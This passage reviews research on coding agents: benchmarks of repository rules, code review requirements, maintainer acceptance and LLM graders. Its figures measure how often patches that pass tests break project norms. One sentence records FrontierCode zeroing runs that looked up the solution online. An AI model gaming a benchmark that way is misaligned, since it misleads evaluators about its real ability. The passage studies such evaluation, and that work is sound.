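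- The task states it, because the request says to round tax on each line. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Gate*, tested whether agents meet requirements that they receive in this way.
- A project document states it, such as a guide for contributors or a context file (a file such as AGENTS.md that tells agents how to work in the repository). Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, built a benchmark called SWE-CC from such documents.
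- It is visible as a pattern in the code, because every existing calculation rounds by line. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, included patterns like this along with written rules.
- It appears only in past review comments, because a reviewer once rejected a change that rounded by invoice. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected requirements from such comments for a benchmark called SWE-Shield.
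- It is recorded nowhere, and only the engineer who set up the partner's connection knows it. None of these benchmarks tests this case. Castle and Rubeck (2026), in *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches*, propose writing such a rule into the repository whenever an expert rejects a plausible repair, but they demonstrate the method with only one model and a synthetic application.

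### Requirements stated in the task

He, Wang and colleagues took requirements from review comments on public Python projects. In one task, a data library silently accepts a type that it can't export. The fix has to raise an error, and the added requirement is that the message name the unsupported type. The researchers had a language model apply each requirement to a suitable place in another repository, insert a bug there, and write one test for the bug and another for the requirement. They kept a task only if one natural fix passed the first test and failed the second, and another fix passed both. This left 303 tasks in 75 projects.

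Four models attempted each task once, with the requirement in their instructions. Of the 1,212 attempts, 644 fixed the bug, but 221 of these (34%) broke the requirement. GPT-5.5 did best. It fixed the bug in 74.9% of tasks, which would have been its score on a benchmark that tested only for the bug. Of those fixes, 70.5% met the requirement, so it fully succeeded in 52.8% of tasks.

When the agents were not told about the requirement, about half of their fixes that passed the first test violated it. Telling them about it helped them meet it, but also seemed to make the bugs harder to fix. The share of bugs fixed fell by less than a percentage point for GPT-5.5 and by 3 to 10 points for the other models.

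The results with the requirement withheld reveal little about local conventions, because each requirement came from a different project and the repository did not have to contain any sign of it. An agent could meet it only through general good practice or luck. The researchers also deliberately chose requirements that a natural fix would break, so the 34% does not estimate how often agents ignore ordinary instructions.

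### Rules in project documents

Dang and colleagues started with the contributor guides, pull request templates and similar files of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. A language model split these documents into 1,759 separate obligations. It kept the 989 that could be judged from an agent's work, then dropped those that were only recommendations. For each of the remaining 823 rules, it wrote a short program that checks whether the rule applies to an agent's run and, if so, whether the agent followed it.

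Django requires the first line of a commit message to be in the past tense and end with a period. The program collects every commit the agent made, and if there are none, the rule does not apply. It then checks that each first line ends with a period and that the leading verb either ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms, such as "made" and "kept".

| First line of the commit message | Verdict |
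|---|---|
| Made Truncator keep HTML entities. | Followed |
| Add truncation to Truncator. | Broken: not in the past tense |
| Added truncation to Truncator | Broken: no period |

This check is crude but accurate. Its results matched a human reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 agent commits. It is one of the 529 checks, out of 823, that are approximate because their rules leave room for interpretation. Two engineers reviewed a sample of 150 checks and accepted 87.2% of them. Counting only the 294 exact checks changes no model's compliance rate by more than 4.7 points, so the approximations don't explain the main results.

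Four models, each in two scaffolds, attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and also had to commit their changes and write a pull request. The instructions linked to the project's rules and told the agent to look at them before starting. Agents resolved about 83% of the tasks but broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. They tried to open the rules in only 28.9% of runs and obtained some of the text in 12.6%, because many attempts failed. Models differed widely, and in the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-5.6 Luna tried to open the rules in 75.6% of runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 2.8%.

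In a second set of runs, the researchers put all of a project's rules into a local file and told the agent to read it. Agents opened the file in 91.6% of runs. Their compliance rose by 8.75 points on average, while the share of tasks they resolved barely changed. They still broke about a third of the rules, so failing to look them up was only part of the problem.

The effect of the file depended on the kind of rule. These figures are averages for the four models in OpenHands:

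| Kind of rule | Compliance with web addresses only | Compliance with the local file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Commit conventions | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull request and release details | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Use of AI in contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents mostly follow style rules without reading them, probably because those rules match common practice. The file helped most with commits and pull requests, where an agent can't rely on general habits. The figures for AI rules are partly unfair to the agents because eighteen checks, most of them on AI use, involve a human contributor. For example, a person may have to certify that they have read and understood the change. An agent working alone can't meet such a requirement.

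The overall figure of 43.1% gives a commit message in the wrong tense the same weight as a missing test, so it doesn't show how often maintainers would reject the work. About half of the violations in resolved runs concerned how the agent worked, such as committing without first running the test suite, and these may not be visible in the finished code. The rules also come from the projects' latest documentation, whereas the tasks start from code that is often years old. An agent that read the older guide in its copy of the repository might therefore have followed a rule that has since changed.

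Rules learned on one project are often useless on another. Dang and colleagues compared the wording of rules from different projects using Jaccard similarity. For two rules with sets of content words A and B, this is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of words in both rules divided by the number in either. Only 12 of the 823 rules (1.5%) scored 0.6 or more against a rule from another project. This understates how much the projects agree, because rules with the same meaning can use different words. "Keep the first line to 71 characters" and "Limit commit summaries to 71 characters" share two content words out of eight, for a score of only 0.25.

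Some projects have contradictory rules. Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask forbids one. No fixed habit can satisfy both, so an agent has to find out which rule applies. It also cannot rely on training to know the rules for a company's private code. A team could therefore learn more from whether an agent looks for rules and applies them than from its overall compliance on well-known projects.

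### Conventions visible in the code

Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, has a rule that an agent must infer. If its encoder rejects text because of certain malformed characters, the existing function that calls the encoder repairs the text and tries again. A comment explains the repair, but it isn't written down anywhere that new functions need the repair too. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a way to process text in chunks, its code called the encoder directly, without the repair. The change passed all 18 tests for the task.

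RepoNorm, a system built by He, Zhang and colleagues, tries to find such conventions before an agent starts work. The first of its two methods is for written rules. A language model reads the repository's documents and configuration files and extracts each rule, along with the files it covers, the conditions under which it applies and any exceptions. RepoNorm then checks each rule against the original text.

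For unwritten conventions, the model proposes a pattern and RepoNorm looks for counterexamples. In Jinja, a library for generating web pages and other text, several functions that reduce a list to one value return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. The first proposed rule was that all such functions do this, but `sum` returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, so RepoNorm narrowed the rule to functions that select one item, such as `first` and `max`. When the current code doesn't settle a question, RepoNorm also searches the repository's history. It saves the accepted rules as text files, arranged by the part of the code they cover.

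On the billing service, RepoNorm might well detect that every calculation rounds by line. It would label this convention "observed" rather than required, because the code is the only evidence for it. An agent could learn from the label not to change the rounding casually, but not why the service rounds that way.

The researchers tested RepoNorm on 121 tasks from six fairly small public Python projects. They identified 160 norms relevant to these tasks and wrote automatic checks for them. If an agent's change for task *i* passes Pᵢ of these checks and fails Fᵢ, then over N tasks the norm compliance rate is

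NCR = (1/N) × Σ Pᵢ / (Pᵢ + Fᵢ)

NCR weights every task equally, however many norms apply to it. For example, an agent that passes four of five checks on one task and one of two on another has an NCR of (80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%, although it passed five of the seven checks (71%).

DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most from RepoNorm's files:

| Measure | No extra guidance | With RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with all norms | 65.6% | 72.6% |
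| Compliance on tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar matters | 33.8% | 49.2% |
| Compliance on program behaviour, interfaces and dependencies | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Tasks passing all functional tests | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Tasks passing all functional tests and all norm checks | 3.3% | 8.3% |

For the other two models, overall compliance rose by 4.7 and 5.8 points, again mostly from matters such as tests and changelogs. All three models also passed the functional tests on more tasks with RepoNorm, by 5.8 to 9.1 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. However, agents used about a third more tokens with the guidance.

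Without any help, agents complied with 88% to 96% of the norms on behaviour and interfaces. This may not carry over to a bespoke system, because the researchers could include only norms for which they found evidence in the repository, and that evidence is probably easier to find in small, tidy projects. Even so, RepoNorm's files fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms. In a sample of the files' entries, about 86% were accurate in every detail, so an agent that trusts the files will sometimes follow a wrong rule.

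### Requirements from code review

Reviewers often ask for things that no document mentions. Yu and colleagues describe a Django bug that produced duplicate database results. Developers first fixed it by adding a call to `distinct()`, but later withdrew the fix because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years after the bug was reported, reviewers compared three solutions and chose one that differed from the original fix. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent using Gemini 3 Pro, it added `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test for the issue.

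SWE-Shield uses design requirements that a language model extracted from review discussions in six projects. People then checked which requirements were relevant to which issues, leaving 1,787 requirements for 495 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Three language models vote on whether an agent's change satisfies or violates each requirement, or whether the requirement doesn't apply. The vote matched human judgement in 80.8% of a sample.

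| Model | Source of tasks | Passed the tests | Satisfied all applicable requirements | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SWE-Bench Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 30.4% | 39.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 34.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro passed the tests on 77.0% of its tasks, but it passed the tests and also satisfied the reviewers' requirements on only 34.6%. The remaining 42.4% include changes to which none of the requirements applied, so not all of them were violations.

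Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the project's design requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied all applicable requirements in 53% of the changes that passed the tests and 48% of those that failed. Across all seven combinations of model and scaffold, the association between passing and satisfying the requirements was at most 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 passed the tests more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but satisfied the requirements slightly less often.

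There are two reasons not to treat these requirements as conditions for accepting a change. First, Yu and colleagues found that some of the changes developers merged did not fully meet them. Second, some requirements come from the review of the pull request that fixed the issue. The agent receives the code as it was before that review, so it could not have looked these requirements up even with access to every earlier comment. In those cases, SWE-Shield tests whether the agent independently makes the same design choice as the reviewers, which is close to the judgement that Naur thought programmers could not write down.

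The researchers also gave agents the requirements and asked them to revise their changes. The share of changes that violated at least one requirement fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in the experiment by He, Wang and colleagues, the extra requirements had a drawback, since all the models except GPT-5 then passed fewer tests.

In one of the remaining violations, the agent failed to reuse in-house code. The project had functions for finding minimum and maximum values, and the guidance told the agent to use them. The agent mentioned them but still wrote its own version for some cases. Tests rarely detect this, because the duplicate gives the right answer. In the billing service, an agent could write a second rounding function that behaves exactly like `round_line`. The problem would appear only when somebody changed one function and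 forgot the other.

### Whether context files help

A context file is the most direct way for a team to give its rules to an agent. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written context files. Four agents attempted each task without a context file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by a language model. The agents also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks with and without generated files.

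Compared with working without a file, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2% on the same tasks and 0.5% on SWE-bench. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

The context files did change the agents' behavior. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python libraries, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. But they were no quicker to find the code that needed changing, even though most of the context files included an overview of the repository.

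Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined whether agents follow context files in real projects. They matched 6,541 commits by Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, each with the version of the context file in force at the time. A language model wrote a script to check each instruction that should leave a trace in the code or the commit. The researchers could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit.

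On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied, but they always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. This split is partly due to small numbers, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer. Yet among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86% were still either always or never followed.

Faulty scripts could also produce such a split. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% correctly checked their instruction. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. Such a script may report a violation every time, even if the agent is following the rule. Other scripts report compliance unless they find a violation, so they may count commits as compliant when the instruction was irrelevant to them. The study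 therefore shows that agents don't reliably obey context files, but the true share of instructions they never follow could be well below or above 37.3%. The study also doesn't show that the files caused the compliance, because agents might have followed many of the instructions anyway.

Agents can obey much of a context file without completing more tasks, because few of the tests that define success depend on what the file says. Using `uv` or adding a changelog entry doesn't make a bug fix more correct. Gloaguen and colleagues also gave agents detailed task descriptions, written by a language model that had seen the original solution, so the agents needed the file less. The RepoNorm experiment fits the first explanation, since most of its clear gains were on matters that functional tests don't check.

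An average over many tasks can also hide a rule's large effect on a few of them. Suppose an agent fails three of the 138 tasks without a context file and passes them with it, because the file contains facts those tasks depend on. Its success rate rises by only 2.2 points, which an experiment of this size could not distinguish from chance.

The rounding rule is a fact of this kind. A sentence in the billing service's context file saying that the partner checks the tax on every line would make no difference to most changes, but it could prevent held payments after a change to the tax calculation. Agents don't follow every instruction, so the start-up should also add a characterisation test for the rounding. Voria and colleagues also recommend supplementing context files with automatic checks.

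## Review by the people who maintain the code

Automatic checks cover only written rules, whereas a maintainer also judges whether a change fits the design and whether the next developer will be able to work with it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a direct measurement of *q*, the chance that a change that passes the tests is also acceptable. The measurement used part of SWE-bench Verified.

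### What maintainers made of patches that passed

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches and failed the other 31. METR normally counted a patch that failed the tests as rejected, and it used these 31 to check that assumption. The 31 patches covered 27 issues, and a valid patch had failed the tests on only one of them.

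For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell the maintainer whether a person or a model had written the patch, which matters because reviewers treat the two differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how readily they would accept revisions that had passed a project's automated checks. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI-generated revision lower than the human one, and 21 rated it higher. METR's maintainers could still have guessed who or what had written a patch, since models have recognisable habits.

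Reviewers are also inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by this human baseline:

normalised rate = share of the model's patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 34% / 68% = 50%.

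On this scale, the maintainers' merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the normalisation, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The normalised gap ranged from 18.3 points on scikit-learn to 43.1 on pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, who may simply have been strict.

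Dividing by the baseline gives only a rough adjustment. With 47 patches, a 95% interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, so the 50% in the example could be anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also ignores that reviewers who reject some good patches probably accept some bad ones. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and 10% of bad ones. If *a* is the share of a model's patches that are good, they will accept 0.68*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*) of them. If they accept 34% of the model's patches, *a* is 41%, not 50%.

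The maintainers' fussiness over details doesn't explain the gap. They also estimated, as a percentage, how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The proportions varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed the tests without working. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but maintainers disliked the code in those patches, so they accepted barely more patches overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially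 weaker than Anthropic's models. A resolve rate would not have shown any of these differences in *q*.

METR also examined whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that led the field when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn the gap narrowed. METR calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right.

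Agents may be able to write mergeable code despite these results. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the complaints about quality. The review was also unusual because the maintainers had no automated checks to consult, although they knew the patches had passed tests, and because METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. All five models are now well behind the best, so *q* for a current agent on these projects could be much higher than one half.

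### How FrontierCode records a maintainer's judgement

METR would have to pay maintainers again to review the next model's patches. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards once, as criteria that a program can apply to any patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.0 of the resulting benchmark, which the company released in June 2026. It has 150 tasks from 36 public repositories. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, though the agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style.

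A criterion is a blocker if the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. Non-blocking criteria cover matters such as readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, however readable it is. Any other patch scores the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, if a task's blockers have a total weight of 6 and its other criteria a total weight of 4, a patch that meets all the blockers and a quarter of the rest by weight scores 7 out of 10.

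The grader checks the criteria in several ways:

- It runs hidden tests of the program's behaviour. If a valid solution might use different names or wording, a language model first adapts the tests to the agent's code.
- It builds the project and runs the project's own formatting and style checks.
- It runs the agent's new tests on the old code, where they must fail.
- It enforces limits on scope, such as which files the agent may change, how many lines, or which function.
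- For qualities that no test can measure, a language model compares the patch with a criterion written in plain English.

Running the new tests on the old code catches tests that would pass even if the agent had done nothing. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code and found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. But a test can fail on the old code and still be weak. The agent's discount test for the billing service would fail on the old version, which has no discounts, but it doesn't check rounding.

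Having a model adapt the hidden tests keeps solutions from failing over arbitrary function names, which made many SWE-bench tasks unfair, but the model may also change a test so that it misses a real fault. To find such weaknesses, each task author tries to get a bad solution past the grader and writes a valid alternative that should pass. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out. Cognition reports a rate of wrongly accepted solutions 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but outsiders can't check this because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination.

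### The LOG_WARNING task

One task that Cognition has published shows what a maintainer can see that a behavioural test can't. The agent works on jsonschema, a command-line program written in C++. It has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that begins a message with "warning:" and sends it to standard error, the channel for diagnostic messages. The agent then has to use this function for every warning in the program.

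Some warnings have several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function, as in this shortened version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and wrote the others directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
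```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the maintainer's version will send the whole warning there, while Opus 4.8's version will send only the first line. The rest will still appear on the screen until someone replaces every stray `std::cerr`. Naur drew this distinction between a change that extends a design and a patch that merely works.

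The maintainer made the first form a blocker, so Opus 4.8's version scores zero. That seems harsh, because the agent was told to use the function in every warning and did use it once per warning. Another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment, and the repair would take minutes. The zero may correctly indicate that this maintainer would not merge the patch as it stands, but it is a poor measure of the remaining work.

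### Three versions and their scores

When Cognition launched FrontierCode 1.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three task sets: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50 (Diamond). GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond.

Version 1.1 kept the sets of 100 and 150 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it gives zero to any run that consulted an internet source containing the solution. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then introduced a harder benchmark in October, with tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Each model's score is for its best reasoning effort:

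| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (Main) | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

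The drops reflect harder tasks and stricter criteria. For the same reason, the rise from 34.3% on version 1.0 to 54.6% on version 1.1 is not a clean measure of progress.

The 45.5% is Claude Opus 5.5's average score, not the share of its patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker usually loses some marks on the other criteria, so at least 45.5% of the patches must clear every blocker. If those patches scored 80% on average, the share would be 57%.

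SWE-2 is Cognition's own model, and Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score on version 1.1. The table gives little evidence that Cognition tuned SWE-2 to the older tasks, although it ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and both models lost about the same amount between the two versions: 26.1 points for SWE-2 and 26.5 for Kimi K3. Cognition also published the less flattering version 2.0 result itself. Epoch AI's listing is not an independent check, because it takes its figures from Cognition's leaderboard.

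For bespoke systems, the most useful addition in version 2.0 is a group of "thoroughness" criteria. They cover requirements that the instruction omits but an agent should infer from it and the code. For example, an instruction may describe a bug in one part of a program when a parallel part has the same bug, and a thorough agent will fix both.

These standards may be higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says its audits often found subtle faults in the merged code. Similarly, the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had accepted.

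### Refactoring and questions about code

Maintainers also restructure code and explain it to colleagues, and tests are a weak way to grade either. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) covers both. Its 284 tasks, taken from public repositories, consist of 70 refactorings, 124 questions about a codebase, and 90 requests for new tests.

A refactoring has to pass the project's tests and meet a list of mandatory criteria, such as removing duplicated logic and deleting code that is no longer needed. A language model judges whether the patch meets each criterion. The eight models that Raghavendra and colleagues compared in one simple scaffold would have scored between 60% and 80% on tests alone. They met all the mandatory criteria roughly 15 to 40 percentage points less often than they passed the tests. The best score on tests and criteria combined was 48.6%, for Claude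 Opus 4.7 in Claude Code.

Agents often added new code without removing the code it was meant to replace. One task in k6, a load-testing tool, was to replace a two-step mechanism with a single method and delete the old methods along with the data they used. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but deleted nothing. It also failed a hidden test because the new method repeated work whose result it should have saved. Leftover code may never produce a wrong answer, but the next developer has to work out which of the two mechanisms is in use.

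In the question tasks, the agent explores and runs the program but submits only an explanation. In one task, it must explain why replies in SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes reach the wrong user. A complete answer must show three things by running the program: that two contacts can share a reply address and the program uses whichever it finds first, that replies to one address can therefore go to different users, and what happens when no contact matches. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address and sent four replies, which established the first two points. It failed the task because it never tried an address that matched no contact.

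GPT-5.4 scored highest on these questions, at 40.8%. The scoring is strict, because an answer must meet every criterion and there are 10.5 per question on average. An answer with an independent 92% chance of meeting each criterion would meet them all only about 42% of the time. In practice, an answer that misses one criterion is probably more likely to miss another, so the average share of criteria met could be lower than 92%, but many of the failed answers must have been largely correct.

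Such questions come close to testing the first of Naur's three abilities, explaining how a program relates to the world. But they can cover only what the agent can observe, which excludes why the billing service rounds.

### Whether the graders agree

METR's study doesn't show how often two maintainers agree, because each patch had a single reviewer. The 68% compares one maintainer's opinion today with the project's decision years ago. Reviewers can fail to resolve their disagreements. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), an analysis of 49,694 reviews in the OpenStack and Qt projects, describes a patch to Qt that one reviewer approved and another blocked because its scope was too narrow. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the developer abandoned the patch. FrontierCode would have made one of those two opinions a criterion.

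More than 20 developers wrote FrontierCode 1.0's tasks for 36 repositories, so the tasks for many repositories probably reflected one person's taste. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing documentation, warns that with one maintainer per repository, personal preferences change what a benchmark measures. It compared maintainers' criteria with criteria that agents had generated without seeing the maintainers' lists. The generated lists covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' lists covered only 59.8% of the 361 generated ones. Many of the extra criteria were routine checks that reviewers leave unsaid, and experts who read the generated lists often agreed with points they had missed. A maintainer's list therefore leaves out some of that maintainer's own standards.

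Researchers usually measure agreement between a model and a person with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each grader answers "yes" to 70% of criteria and they agree on 90%. By chance they would agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, so κ is (0.90 − 0.58) / 0.42, or 0.76. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

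Raghavendra and colleagues compared three models with people on 200 individual judgements and found agreement (kappa) of 0.78 to 0.88. They used the best of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, as their grader. The agreement is good, but the job is fairly easy because each criterion covers one specific thing. The comparison shows that a model can apply a criterion, but it doesn't test whether the criteria are the right ones.

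Judging a whole patch is harder. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a test on 115 patches for bugs in Google's internal code. The model's kappa with the human raters was 0.75 on the 70.4% of patches where the raters were unanimous, and 0.57 on the rest. Even on the unanimous patches, the raters had judged invalid a fifth of those the model accepted. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) reports about 90% agreement between a model and people who had compared agents' patches for 79 Linux kernel bugs with the developers' own. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a model comparing two patches may choose differently when their order is reversed.

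A grader may also become less accurate as agents change. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge patches from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, using 250 of its tasks. The models accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. Better agents may make more convincing mistakes. But Li classified patches as failed using the benchmark's tests, some of which reject correct solutions. Stronger agents probably write more correct patches that such tests reject, in which case the models were sometimes right to accept them. Having people review the patches would help to separate the two explanations, but Li has not yet done this.

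Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to compare scores only under the same version of the grading model. This keeps the grader constant, but it would not remove the effect Li found. In Li's data, correcting for the grader's known errors on an older agent raised the average error in comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li recommends checking a sample of the current agents' patches each time.

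This evidence comes from public projects, most of them well known, except for the Google patches, which all concern one class of bug. A company's standards may be lower or higher. The maintainers of a public library have to support a change for years for people they don't know, so they may refuse code that a start-up would accept to meet a deadline. A bank might refuse a clean patch because it leaves no record for auditors. METR's estimate that about half of passing patches are acceptable therefore can't be used as the value of *q* at another organisation.

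## Knowledge held by colleagues rather than in the repository

Whether a company can accept a change also depends on facts that its staff know but its code does not contain. At the billing start-up, the sales manager may have promised a customer that its invoice layout will not change until after its June audit. The founder may have agreed years ago that one early customer never pays late fees. Project documents and old review comments record some of these facts, but the code at best shows their results. A line that skips late fees for customer 17 shows that there is an exception, but not whether it has an end date or should also cover a new fee.

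### Noticing, finding and asking

The agent that added discounts could have prevented the held payments by asking somebody, but it would have had to do several things right, starting with noticing that something was missing. Its new calculation gave a clue by changing the tax on invoices without discounts, which nobody had requested.

It then had to find the right person to ask. The repository's history names the engineer who wrote the old rounding, who was a better choice than the finance manager. If the agent had asked the finance manager whether it could round once per invoice, the reply would have been that British tax rules allow it, which is correct. Asking the engineer "Does anything depend on these figures staying the same to the penny?" is more likely to remind them of the partner than asking what the law permits.

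An agent that asks about everything is a nuisance. Suppose a question costs *c* in a colleague's time, a wrong assumption would cost *L*, and the assumption is wrong with probability *p*. If the answer would prevent the loss, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*

If an answer takes £10 of an engineer's time and a night of held payments costs £2,000, the agent should ask even when the chance of a problem is 1%. If the possible mistake is a badly worded button that costs £20 to correct, it should ask only when the chance is above 50%.

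### A simulated software company

*TheAgentCompany* (2024), an early benchmark of office work, let agents message simulated colleagues for information missing from a task. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a coding benchmark around such conversations, with 101 development assignments in 101 real repositories. In each assignment, the agent joins a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, who have different responsibilities and limited knowledge. The agent starts with a brief handoff and has to collect requirements from colleagues and workplace records, some of which conflict. Hidden tests then check its code.

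Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, a German article about the benchmark, gives more detail. The handoff averages just over 200 words, and the decisive requirements are typically spread over six colleagues. The agent has eight hours and finishes by writing a handover note. These are the results for the three best of the eleven models:

| Model | Tests of the requested change passed | Assignments completed |
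|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

The two measures differ so much because an assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. If two assignments have ten tests each, an agent that passes all ten on one and three on the other passes 65% of the tests and completes one assignment. An agent that passes seven and six also passes 65% but completes neither. The leading models were like the second agent, failing at least one test in more than nine assignments out of ten. The completion rate exaggerates how much work remains, since a single missing detail might take a colleague ten minutes to add. The test pass rate understates it, since a company often can't release a feature that meets only two-thirds of its requirements.

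Missing knowledge explains only part of the failure. When Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, the share of tests each passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither completed more assignments. Only 8 of 101 runs completed the assignment (95% interval about 4% to 15%), so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

The size of the assignments is probably another reason. According to Cornelißen, the reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files, whereas those in SWE-Bench Pro change 107 lines. Agents do better in some simulated companies where the work is not programming. *ORGWorld* (2026) simulates nine-hour workdays with 15 colleagues and a company handbook. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days without breaking a rule, but 13 of the 18 models tested stayed below 20%.

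### How requirements get lost

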